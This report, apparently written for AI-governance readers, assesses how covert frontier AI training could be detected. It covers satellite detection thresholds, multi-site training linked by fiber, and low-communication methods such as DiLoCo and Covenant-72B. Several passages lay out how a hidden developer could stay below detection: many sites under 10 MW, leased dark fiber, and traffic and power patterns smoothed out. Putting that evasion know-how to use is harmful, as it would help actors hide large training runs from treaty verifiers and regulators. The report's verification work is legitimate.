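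The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, and describes automated detection as still mainly conceptual. Its study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Private researchers would also have to pay at least $120 million for one set of images of the contiguous United States, since commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer and the area is roughly 8 million square kilometers. Intelligence services have their own satellites, and nobody outside them knows how well they search.

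One satellite search picked out an AI data center by its air pollution, without assuming where the sources were. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, powers its Colossus 2 site in Memphis with gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide across the contiguous United States in 2026 with those from the two previous years. For August and September, the turbine site ranked first among 227,072 grid cells. In some versions of the search for April to July, it came second to a Colorado wildfire.

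This method needs a very large site that generates its own power. The signal stayed small while the turbines had less than 0.7 GW of capacity. The turbines without catalytic exhaust treatment emitted about 0.46 kg of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, so a 10 MW site powered by them would emit under 5 kg an hour, about 2% of the fleet's average. With exhaust treatment it would emit about a tenth as much, and with grid power almost nothing. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) also reports detecting the Colossus 2 turbines, using pixels of 2 by 4.5 km. At that resolution, an analyst can locate a new source of combustion only to within a neighborhood, and still has to find out what the electricity is for.

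### The evidence for a 10 MW threshold

Nobody appears to have published a measured detection threshold, with hit and false-alarm rates for sites of each size. Papers on verifying AI treaties mostly offer judgments. Wasil and colleagues, who are among the more optimistic, find infrared images particularly promising because computing hardware gives off heat that is hard to mask. They also expect machine learning to make searches more effective.

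Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that states could use both visible and infrared satellite images within a year. But they doubt that the images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and warn that even other industrial buildings may be mistaken for data centers. They suggest that infrared images might reveal a data center because its temperature stays nearly the same all day. There are few public tests of that idea, although the satellite company SatVu has released a thermal image that it says shows which parts of an American data center are active. Baker and colleagues rate satellite images as "less robust" than their main verification methods.

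The closest thing to a measurement of the smallest detectable site comes from a data center classifier, software that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four misses are too few to show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten report no false-alarm rate, so an analyst cannot tell how many sites the software would wrongly flag across a whole country. They caution that their detection threshold rests on this single analysis, and that a greater effort or an intelligence agency might find smaller sites. They also think nobody could rule out a site of 10 to 100 MW if its owner were actively hiding it.

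If 10 MW is roughly right, an unnoticed site could do a great deal of training. At 1,500 W per chip, it could run about 6,700 H100s, which at 35% utilization would perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the European threshold. Over the 740 days that Rahman allows a patient evader under a treaty, they would perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, above California's threshold. MIRI's proposed ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, which a site could reach in 100 days on about half a megawatt, the size of two of the data centers that Clymer's software missed.

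## Large sites joined by dedicated fiber

A developer who splits a training run among several sites makes each site smaller, but the sites must then exchange data for as long as the run lasts. The usual training method moves so much data that companies lay dedicated fiber-optic cable between their data centers, and some analysts expect the cable to reveal the sites. That is plausible for the enormous runs that developers may attempt around 2030, but much less plausible for a run of 10^26 FLOP, whose traffic would fit on about one pair of fibers in an existing cable.

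### How several sites train one model

At each step of training, the chips process a batch of data and compute a gradient, the small change to every weight that would reduce the model's errors on that batch. In data parallelism, each site holds a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The sites then average their gradients, in an exchange called an all-reduce, and each site applies the same average to its copy. Training is synchronous if every site waits for the others to finish a step before starting the next. The shares can differ in size, so a site with 75,000 chips can take three-quarters as much data as a site with 100,000.

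Software can also divide the model itself, giving chips different layers or different parts of one calculation. Splitting a calculation requires almost constant communication, so Nvidia recommends doing this only within one data center. Between data centers, it prefers data parallelism or division by layers. With data parallelism, each data center first combines the gradients from its own chips, which greatly reduces the data sent over the long-distance link.

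In synchronous training, every chip waits for the slowest one. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) point out in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that a single chip running 10% slow slows the entire run by 10%. A slow link between two sites can also delay the run, because chips at both sites may sit idle until the data arrives.

### Delay and bandwidth

The length of the cable and its bandwidth, the number of bits it carries per second, determine how long a synchronization takes:

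synchronization time = cable length × 5 microseconds per km + data to send ÷ bandwidth

Light travels through ordinary glass fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Hollow-core fiber, in which light travels mostly through air, reduces the delay by about a third. Developers have more control over bandwidth, since they can add fiber. The sites send each other the gradient, which has one number per weight, usually 16 bits long. A model with a trillion weights therefore produces 16 trillion bits at every step.

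In October 2025, Epoch AI applied this reasoning to an extreme case in an article on decentralized training. It imagined a data center beside each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, all with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, connected by a 4,800 km ring of cable. Together the sites would draw 10 GW and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4. They would train a model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens (word fragments).

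The batch size sets the time available for each step. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch barely improves the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolates from published research that this limit grows with the square root of the amount of training data, which gives a limit of 1.1 billion tokens per batch for this run. The run would then take about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI accepts a slowdown of at most 5%, so each synchronization may take up to about 250 milliseconds.

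The signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km, and the switches at the 23 sites add less than 1 millisecond. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is 1.15 petabits (1.15 × 10^15 bits), which a link of 6 petabits per second carries in about 190 milliseconds. The total is just under 220 milliseconds. In a ring, each link carries the same amount of data however many sites there are, so adding sites requires more links but not faster ones.

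Each link would carry six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. One fiber pair can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, or 51 terabits per second, so each link would need about 120 pairs. Epoch AI estimates $53,000 per km to bury the cable and $6,700 per km for the fiber and its casing, or roughly $290 million for the ring. Switches would add $120 million, bringing the total to about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings and chips. This total excludes the amplifiers along the route, which Epoch AI estimates would cost no more than $5 million.

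The result depends heavily on the batch size, which is an extrapolation. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens. If Epoch AI's hypothetical model needed batches that small, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and the same synchronization could lengthen the run by about 80%. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because chips can start sending some layers' gradients while still computing the rest.

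Patel and colleagues thought in 2024 that the 43-millisecond round trip between the American coasts would be hard for standard synchronous training to overcome. That delay is under 1% of a 4.8-second training step but 16% of a 0.27-second one.

### What companies have built and tested

Google has trained leading models synchronously across data centers since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes linking pods in several data centers. Each pod is a group of thousands of Google's TPU chips. Google split the model within each pod and used data parallelism between pods. It trained Gemini 2.5 in a similar way, on several pods of 8,960 chips each, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

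*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) reports a "goodput" of 93% for Gemini 2.5, compared with 97% for Gemini 1.0 at a smaller scale. Goodput is the share of normal training speed that remains after interruptions such as hardware failures, which happened several times an hour during the Gemini 2.5 run. It measures reliability, so it doesn't show how much the distance between buildings slowed training.

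Google has not published that distance. Epoch AI suspects that the Gemini 2.5 pods stood in two to four neighboring buildings and drew between 20 and 200 MW in total. Google also has larger groups of campuses. Patel and colleagues described three sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha, about 25 km from each other, and a fourth about 80 km away in Lincoln, Nebraska, and expected the group to form a gigawatt cluster by 2026. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, claim that Google's newest network can join more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster. Google does not appear to have reported a training run of that size.

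Microsoft has linked sites that are much farther apart. Its two Fairwater data centers, near Atlanta and in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, are about 1,100 km apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". The company presented the pair as a working system in November 2025, but the first Wisconsin building began operating in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

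By July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the Wisconsin site had 369 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 446,000 H100s, and expected it to reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts that site at 636 MW and 769,000 H100-equivalents, after two more buildings opened in June. Microsoft says the network is meant for training runs that span both sites, but it doesn't name a model trained that way in either of its accounts of the network, so there is no public example of such a run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model trained in several data centers, though nobody outside the company knows how far apart they were.

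Nvidia ran the best public test of training over a long distance. In 2025 it trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips, first in one data center in Chicago and then with half of the chips in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run kept more than 96% of the original speed, and utilization fell from 51% to 49%. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip, roughly double the 10 milliseconds light would need in a straight fiber, because of the real route and its equipment. The software kept most of this delay from slowing the training by sending the gradients in pieces while the chips kept computing.

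*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the fiber manufacturer Corning, found by contrast that long distances greatly slow training. The paper simulated training a model with 175 billion weights on 8,192 chips split between two data centers. With H100s and ordinary fiber, training took about 26 times as long at 1,000 km as at 300 meters. Doubling the bandwidth in a smaller configuration sped up training by less than 1%, which shows that the delay was responsible. The paper recommends distances of 10 to 100 km.

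The disagreement probably comes mainly from how often the sites wait for each other. Corning's simulated sites synchronize layer by layer, so a step can incur the delay many times, whereas Epoch AI's design incurs it once. The simulation also assumes that the chips compute at their theoretical peak, which leaves less computing time to overlap with the delay. Corning and Nvidia both have something to sell, but Nvidia's result comes from real hardware, so it is the better guide to what a competent developer could achieve at that scale.

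Smaller experiments and proposals suggest that the quality of the line is still a problem. *GeoPipe* (2025) linked 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centers over an optical network that guarantees fixed delays and no lost data, because shared long-distance links lose packets. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) treats ordinary synchronous training as infeasible over long, low-capacity links and proposes moving some of the computation into the network equipment. Epoch AI calculates that a 10-gigabit-per-second company internet connection could synchronize a model of only 560 million weights in under a second. A covert developer using this method would therefore want reserved, though not necessarily new, fiber.

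### How much fiber a smaller run needs

Epoch AI's figure of 120 pairs is for a run 500 times larger than 10^26 FLOP, but its assumptions can be scaled down. If a developer trains a model on a fixed number of tokens per weight, the computation grows with the square of the model's size, so a run 500 times smaller trains a model about 22 times smaller, with 3.2 trillion weights. The training data also shrinks 22-fold, the batch shrinks by the square root of that, and each step lasts 22.5 seconds instead of 4.8. The sites then have much less data to send and more time to send it.

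The table keeps the 4,800 km ring, the 5% slowdown and 51 terabits per second for each fiber pair.

| Run | Weights | Time per step | Bandwidth per link | Fiber pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days (Epoch AI's design) | 72 trillion | 4.8 seconds | 6,000 Tbps | 120 |
| 10^27 FLOP in 100 days | 10 trillion | 12.6 seconds | 270 Tbps | 6 |
| 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 3.2 trillion | 22.5 seconds | 47 Tbps | 1 |
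| 10^26 FLOP in 740 days | 3.2 trillion | 167 seconds | 6 Tbps | An eighth of one |

These figures depend on batch size, which Epoch AI is uncertain about. If the 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP were limited to batches no larger than DeepSeek-V3's, each link would need four fiber pairs instead of one. Four pairs would still not justify digging a new trench where a cable already existed.

### What fiber can prove

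In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about decentralized training are overstated, mainly because so few companies own enough chips. They add that even a developer with sites too small to notice would have to connect them with huge amounts of cable, and that this construction would be easy to track.

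New long-distance cable leaves several kinds of evidence. Crews dig for hundreds of kilometers, typically along highways, and need permits from every jurisdiction they cross. According to Patel and colleagues, operators place amplifiers every 60 to 100 km, so Epoch AI's ring would have 48 to 80 of them. Its 23 sites would also need about 5,500 large switches. A few companies, including Ciena, Nokia and Cisco, supply most of the specialized equipment for long-haul networks, and an intelligence service could watch their orders. Links of up to about 120 km leave less evidence, because a developer can buy transceivers that plug straight into ordinary switches and need no amplifiers.

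Legitimate construction makes this evidence hard to interpret. Zayo, an American network company, is building more than 8,000 miles (13,000 km) of new long-haul fiber for AI traffic, nearly three times the length of Epoch AI's ring. Casper (2026) reports in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* that Nvidia is only a customer of the network and that Zayo will sell the remaining capacity to others. An analyst who spotted one of these trenches would learn very little about who planned to use the fiber.

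A developer may be able to lease existing fiber instead of digging a trench. Companies that bury cable usually install far more fiber than they need because most of the cost is in the digging. The unused strands are called dark fiber. Zayo's network contains 32 million miles of fiber along 224,000 miles of route, an average of about 70 pairs per mile of route. Leasing one pair for a run of 10^26 FLOP would require a contract and perhaps some equipment at each end.

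At a far larger scale, Microsoft has put 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber into its AI network, some of it cable acquired years earlier and repurposed. Lightpath is connecting two planned gigawatt campuses in Michigan and Wisconsin, and also describes combining new construction with its existing network and partners' fiber (Lightpath, 2026).

Fiber leases create records. A regulator could ask network operators for every customer that reserves several terabits per second between two places with no obvious need for it, such as a warehouse and an industrial park. That much capacity would be suspicious for an ordinary business, though not for a cloud provider. Records would be most revealing where fiber is scarce. Patel and colleagues mention cities outside the United States where even the largest cloud companies get only two to four fiber pairs, and undersea cables with eight to twelve. A foreign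 intelligence service would have to obtain such records covertly.

Even if an analyst confirms a large, private link between two AI sites, the link shows only that the sites could train a model together. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network designed for pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, with work allocated among sites as needed. Two data centers may also exchange backups, training data or finished models.

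The pattern of traffic would be better evidence than the cable. In the simplest form of synchronous training, the sites send nothing to each other for most of a step, then send each other equal amounts of data in a burst, and repeat this hundreds of thousands of times. Encryption hides the content of the traffic but not its volume or timing. An observer who could measure the traffic might estimate the model's size from the size of the bursts.

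The sites' electricity demand could also rise and fall together, because their chips pause at the same moments. Epoch AI notes that large clusters can cause power swings of hundreds of megawatts.

Developers have ordinary engineering reasons to remove both patterns. Nvidia's software spreads the exchange over the step to keep the chips busy, which also flattens the bursts. Microsoft smooths its electricity demand with extra computing work, power limits on the chips and energy storage, because the grid needs stability. A network operator could see the traffic on a service it runs, but a customer who leases dark fiber installs its own equipment and might not share any measurements with the fiber's owner.

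Fiber is therefore weak evidence of a joint run, though it can be a good lead. A permit, a contractor or a press release may identify where a cable from a known AI site ends. Lightpath's announcement, for example, names both towns and gives delivery dates. A new high-capacity connection could also give an analyst reason to look more closely at a building they already suspect. Proof that two sites trained the same model would still have to come from inside them. A lack of new fiber provides little reassurance about any run near 10^26 FLOP.

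### What splitting does to the detection threshold

Splitting a run among large sites barely helps to hide it. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design draws about 300 MW, roughly 30 times the 10 MW detection threshold. By Epoch AI's assumptions, that site alone could perform 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, 15 times California's threshold. Building at this scale also takes many people. Microsoft's project in Mount Pleasant employed about 10,000 construction workers, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). With 23 such sites, analysts would have 23 chances to find the first one, and its connections could lead them to others.

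At this scale, splitting a run across sites can conceal its size. The largest site in the design draws 779 MW. An analyst who assumed that a run must fit in one data center would underestimate what the developer could do by a factor of about 13. Adding up all the sites that share high-capacity links, even without proof that they have ever worked together, gives a safer estimate of the largest run a country or company could attempt.

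Epoch AI set the 300 MW minimum because it was looking for enough electricity for a 10 GW run. It mentions that a developer could spread training over more than 1,000 sites with different methods, but sees little advantage in very small data centers "except perhaps for concealing them".

Nvidia's test already used much smaller sites. If its chips were H100s, the 1,536 at each location would have drawn about 2.3 MW, well below the detection threshold. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 50 MW of H100s, so three equal sites would still draw 17 MW each, and a developer would need at least five to bring each down to the threshold. Fiber would not prevent a developer from using that many sites, and newer training methods exchange far less data, so they don't need even a reserved fiber pair.

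## Training methods that need little communication between sites

Most methods that let sites train separately and exchange only small updates build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Groups of companies and volunteers have since trained models over the internet with such methods, including one with 72 billion weights, but with only about a thousandth of the computation used for the largest models.

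### How DiLoCo works

In ordinary data parallelism, the sites average their gradients at every training step. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) instead adapts a scheme from federated learning, which trains a shared model on devices that keep their own data.

All sites start from the same weights, θ_old. Each site then trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, using a standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). Afterwards it subtracts its new weights from θ_old. The result has one number per weight and captures everything the site learned in those H steps. The sites average these differences into a single set, Δ, and treat it as if it were a gradient, which is why researchers call it a pseudo-gradient. They use it to update the shared weights:

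v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

Here η is the outer learning rate, which sets the size of the update, and v is the momentum, a running total that carries over a fraction μ of earlier updates. Every site then replaces its weights with θ_new and starts the next round. If μ were 0 and η were 1, the new weights would be the average of all the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly and momentum worked best.

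In the main test, eight workers (groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model) trained a model with 150 million weights and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a synchronous run that used the same computation and communicated 500 times as much. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

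The models in that paper had 60 to 400 million weights, which was very small even for 2023. DiLoCo also lacks a full theoretical justification. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that Δ is generally not the gradient of any function, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

### Smaller updates and less waiting

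Sites that exchange updates less often can use a much slower link. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. To keep the chips computing at least half the time, the sites would need a link of 324 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) with ordinary data parallelism, but only 4.3 Gbit/s if they exchanged updates every 100 steps.

Plain DiLoCo still sends a full set of weights at once, and every site waits for it to arrive. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and staggers the exchanges. With two fragments and 100 local steps, for example, the sites exchange the first fragment after steps 100 and 200, and the second after steps 150 and 250. They keep training while a fragment travels, and a few steps later they blend the shared version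 into their own. They also round each number to 4 bits before sending it.

In the team's simulation, links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s were enough to keep the chips busy 95% of the time for models of 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion weights. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s to do the same. Large models don't need much faster links than small ones because the computation in each step grows faster than the number of weights, which leaves more time to send them. The simulation ignored delays inside each data center, and the team's real training runs used only two sites and models of up to 4 billion weights.

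Each site also needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. Douillard and Donchev's team counts 12 bytes per weight for the weights and the optimizer's records, or 1.2 terabytes for a model with 100 billion weights. Plain DiLoCo needs two-thirds more, but streaming can keep most of the extra data in a server's ordinary memory.

A more recent variant, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, does not require all sites to agree exactly on the weights. Each site mixes its weights with those of a few others, and some of this mixing happens while training continues. In tests on models of up to about a billion weights, chips were busier than with DiLoCo, and training progressed about as well.

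Developers can shrink the updates themselves much further. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. Sparsification sends only the largest changes and skips the rest. Both lose information, so developers add error feedback, in which each site stores whatever it didn't send and adds it to its next update. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined the three in a method called SparseLoCo:

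sent = Q(Top-k(β × e_old + Δ))

e_new = β × e_old + Δ − sent

In these equations, Δ is the difference in one site's weights, e is its store of unsent changes, β is a decay factor of 0.95, Top-k selects the largest values and Q rounds them. SparseLoCo divides the update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends the largest 64 from each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits, at 32 bits per value, to 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction.

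Rounding updates to 2 bits without error feedback seems to make the model much worse. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found that 4-bit updates raised the loss (prediction error) of a model with 2 billion weights by 0.09%, while 2-bit updates raised it by 32%. Error feedback is probably why SparseLoCo can use 2 bits.

### A worked example with 72 billion weights

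A full update for a model with 72 billion weights takes up 288 gigabytes at 32 bits (4 bytes) per weight. The Covenant-72B run allowed 20 minutes for 30 local steps, or 40 seconds per step. At that pace, each site would have to upload the following amounts.

| Method | Size of one update | Time between updates | Average upload speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 288 GB | 40 seconds | 58 Gbit/s |
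| Exchange after 30 local steps | 288 GB | 20 minutes | 1.9 Gbit/s |
| 30 local steps and 146-fold compression | 2 GB | 20 minutes | 13 Mbit/s |

The two savings multiply to a factor of about 4,400. If the uncompressed updates used 16-bit numbers, as they commonly do, the first two rows would fall by half and the total saving to about 2,200-fold.

Downloading takes more capacity than uploading because each site in a SparseLoCo run fetches every other site's compressed update. With 20 sites, each one receives about 37 GB per round, or 250 Mbit/s on average, which a good office internet connection could carry. The download grows with the number of sites, so a run with 1,000 sites would need a different way to combine the updates.

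### The cost of adding sites

DiLoCo produces a slightly worse model as the number of sites increases, because the copies of the model, called replicas, drift apart between exchanges. Charles and colleagues measured this by training with 2, 4 and 8 replicas that exchanged updates every 30 steps, and comparing the final loss with that of ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of data.

In these experiments, a developer would need about 23% more computation to make up for a loss that is 1% higher. Loss under ordinary training was proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.095, and computation grew with the square of the size. Matching a lower loss therefore multiplies the computation by the ratio of the higher loss to the lower one, raised to the power 21. The table gives the increase in loss and the extra computation it implies.

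| Weights | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% (1.15×) | +2.0% (1.5×) | +3.9% (2.2×) |
| 550 million | +0.2% (1.03×) | +0.7% (1.2×) | +1.7% (1.4×) |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% (0.97×) | +0.3% (1.06×) | +1.1% (1.25×) |
| 10 billion | −0.2% (0.96×) | +0.3% (1.06×) | Not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two replicas the larger models were slightly better than with ordinary training. For the 10-billion-weight model, the team predicted the best training settings from smaller models instead of searching for them, and the predictions worked. The best outer learning rate depended on the number of replicas and how often they exchanged updates, but hardly at all on model size, so a developer can find it on small models with little compute.

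*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) interprets the same experiments as showing that eight replicas need 1.5 times as much computation as one. Extending that trend, it calculates that 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much computation as a centralized run. The paper calls this a naive estimate, and the extrapolation goes from eight replicas to more than a thousand times as many.

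The few tests with more than eight replicas used small models, and their results are mixed. In the 2023 DiLoCo experiments, every worker trained for the same number of steps, so 64 workers used eight times the computation of eight workers, but they improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96 on the model with 150 million weights. Douillard and Rush's team tried 16 replicas on a model with 2 billion weights. Its average score on text benchmarks was 54.5, against 54.4 with eight replicas, but its average on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 33.6. The team expects larger models and more training data to reduce this loss.

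### Decoupled DiLoCo

In earlier versions of DiLoCo, sites have to wait for each other at each exchange, so one slow or broken site delays all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes the need to wait.

Each group of chips, or learner, trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A separate program called the syncer keeps the shared copy on ordinary processors. In the team's tests, the model was split into 24 fragments, and the syncer updated one at each step. The syncer needs contributions from only a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, and ignores offline learners. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data since their last exchange. A learner that returns after a long failure copies its state from a healthy one.

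The quorum can be a single learner, but the syncer then combines too few contributions. The team showed this with eight learners of unequal speed, running on two generations of TPUs. Waiting for all eight wasted 16% of the computing time. A quorum of one wasted none, but the model's average score on image benchmarks dropped from 37.6 to 25.7. When the syncer also waited up to about one training step for late contributions, the average recovered to 37.0 with no lost time.

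The most striking published figures come from simulations. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so that one fails every 26 seconds, training with eight learners kept 88% of its computing time useful. The blog post that announced the method, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares this with 27% for conventional training, but that figure is for a run that halts at every failure. A conventional run that can continue with fewer chips reaches 58%, according to the full paper. Also in simulation, the method cut the bandwidth required to train a model with 5 billion weights at eight data centers from 198 Gbit/s to 0.84 Gbit/s.

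The model quality results come from real training on the order of a thousand chips, although the team simulated most of the hardware failures. Eight learners trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. It averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. After further fine-tuning, the Decoupled DiLoCo version did better on math problems and worse on a test of knowledge. Douillard, Rush and colleagues acknowledge a contrary 2025 result from Acker and colleagues, whose own variant of DiLoCo trained a worse model than data parallelism did.

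Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four regions of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. The connections between regions carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which Douillard describes as achievable with existing internet connections between data centers. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the learners in one data center, and more than 20 times faster than ordinary data parallelism over the same links. The paper calls the second comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large synchronous run would reserve more bandwidth. For this run the team reports speed but not model quality, so the evidence on quality comes from the other experiments.

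### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

Google owned all the chips and the links between them, but two other projects pooled hardware from many owners over the public internet.

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 sites took part, with 112 H100s in total. The run used DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit updates. The sites computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 82% of the time.

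Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues describe as the largest training run of this kind, followed in March 2026. It used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join without permission and earn rewards through a blockchain. A validator program tested whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions on a sample of data, and used the results to choose up to 20 updates per round. A developer who owned all the sites wouldn't need this screening. On average, 16.9 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run.

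The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, using the standard approximation of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly half the amount at which MIRI's proposed treaty would ban a training run. The run would have lasted about 80 days if each round took 20 minutes of computing. While computing, each chip did about 5 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, just under a quarter of a Blackwell chip's 16-bit peak. EPRI considers 30–40% typical.

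Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates added only 70 seconds per round, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with their stated connection speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, uploading a 2 GB update would take more than two minutes, and downloading the other 19 would take about ten. The figures would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster.

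The table compares the model's scores with those of INTELLECT-1 and two models trained in conventional clusters, K2 from the open research project LLM360 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. Each score is the percentage of questions answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
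| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training location | Internet | Internet | One cluster | One cluster |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

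Covenant-72B scored about as well as the two centralized models, with less training data. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in their data, tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens), training recipes and number of tokens. They suspect that data quality explains most of the score differences in both directions.

LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since become much better at selecting training text, so a 2026 recipe should beat it with the same computation. Covenant-72B's good results may therefore come partly from its data, which could hide any harm the training method did to performance. Measuring that harm would require training the same model on the same data in one cluster, as the Google teams did with much smaller models.

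The project also had problems that a centralized run would avoid or handle more easily. Fewer people took part than planned, so the team extended the training schedule. Late in the run the model's progress stalled, and the team reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 to get the model improving again.

### Other ways to divide the work

According to Epoch AI, Pluralis Research split a model with 8 billion weights by layers among different machines. No site has to hold the whole model, so consumer graphics cards can participate. The machines must constantly exchange intermediate results, but Pluralis compressed these by up to 100-fold.

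Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because machines can generate attempts at a task with a copy of the model that is a few updates out of date. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, using more than 800 machines to generate attempts. These machines did four times as much computation as those updating the weights. The company trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

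### The distance from the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than was used to train the largest models, such as Grok 4. But the compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI calculated that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

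Covenant-72B did not narrow the gap with frontier runs. It was under way when Epoch AI published its estimate, and its total computation is within the range that Epoch AI gave for earlier runs. It used about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4, and if the frontier's recent trend continued, the largest runs of mid-2026 would be about 5,000 times larger than Covenant-72B. To stay on the 20-fold trend, an internet project would have to complete a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026.

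Epoch AI thinks bandwidth won't be the main obstacle. It estimates that with 4-bit updates and sparsification, INTELLECT-1's approach could train a model eight times larger, using about 64 times as much computation. Streaming the updates could double the model's size again and quadruple the computation. Together, these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, over similar internet connections. This assumes the methods work together at that scale, which nobody has yet shown.

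The harder problem is assembling enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest collaborative computing effort so far. At its peak it performed 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Based on these two examples, Epoch AI expects that internet projects could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but it doubts that they will reach the frontier this decade.

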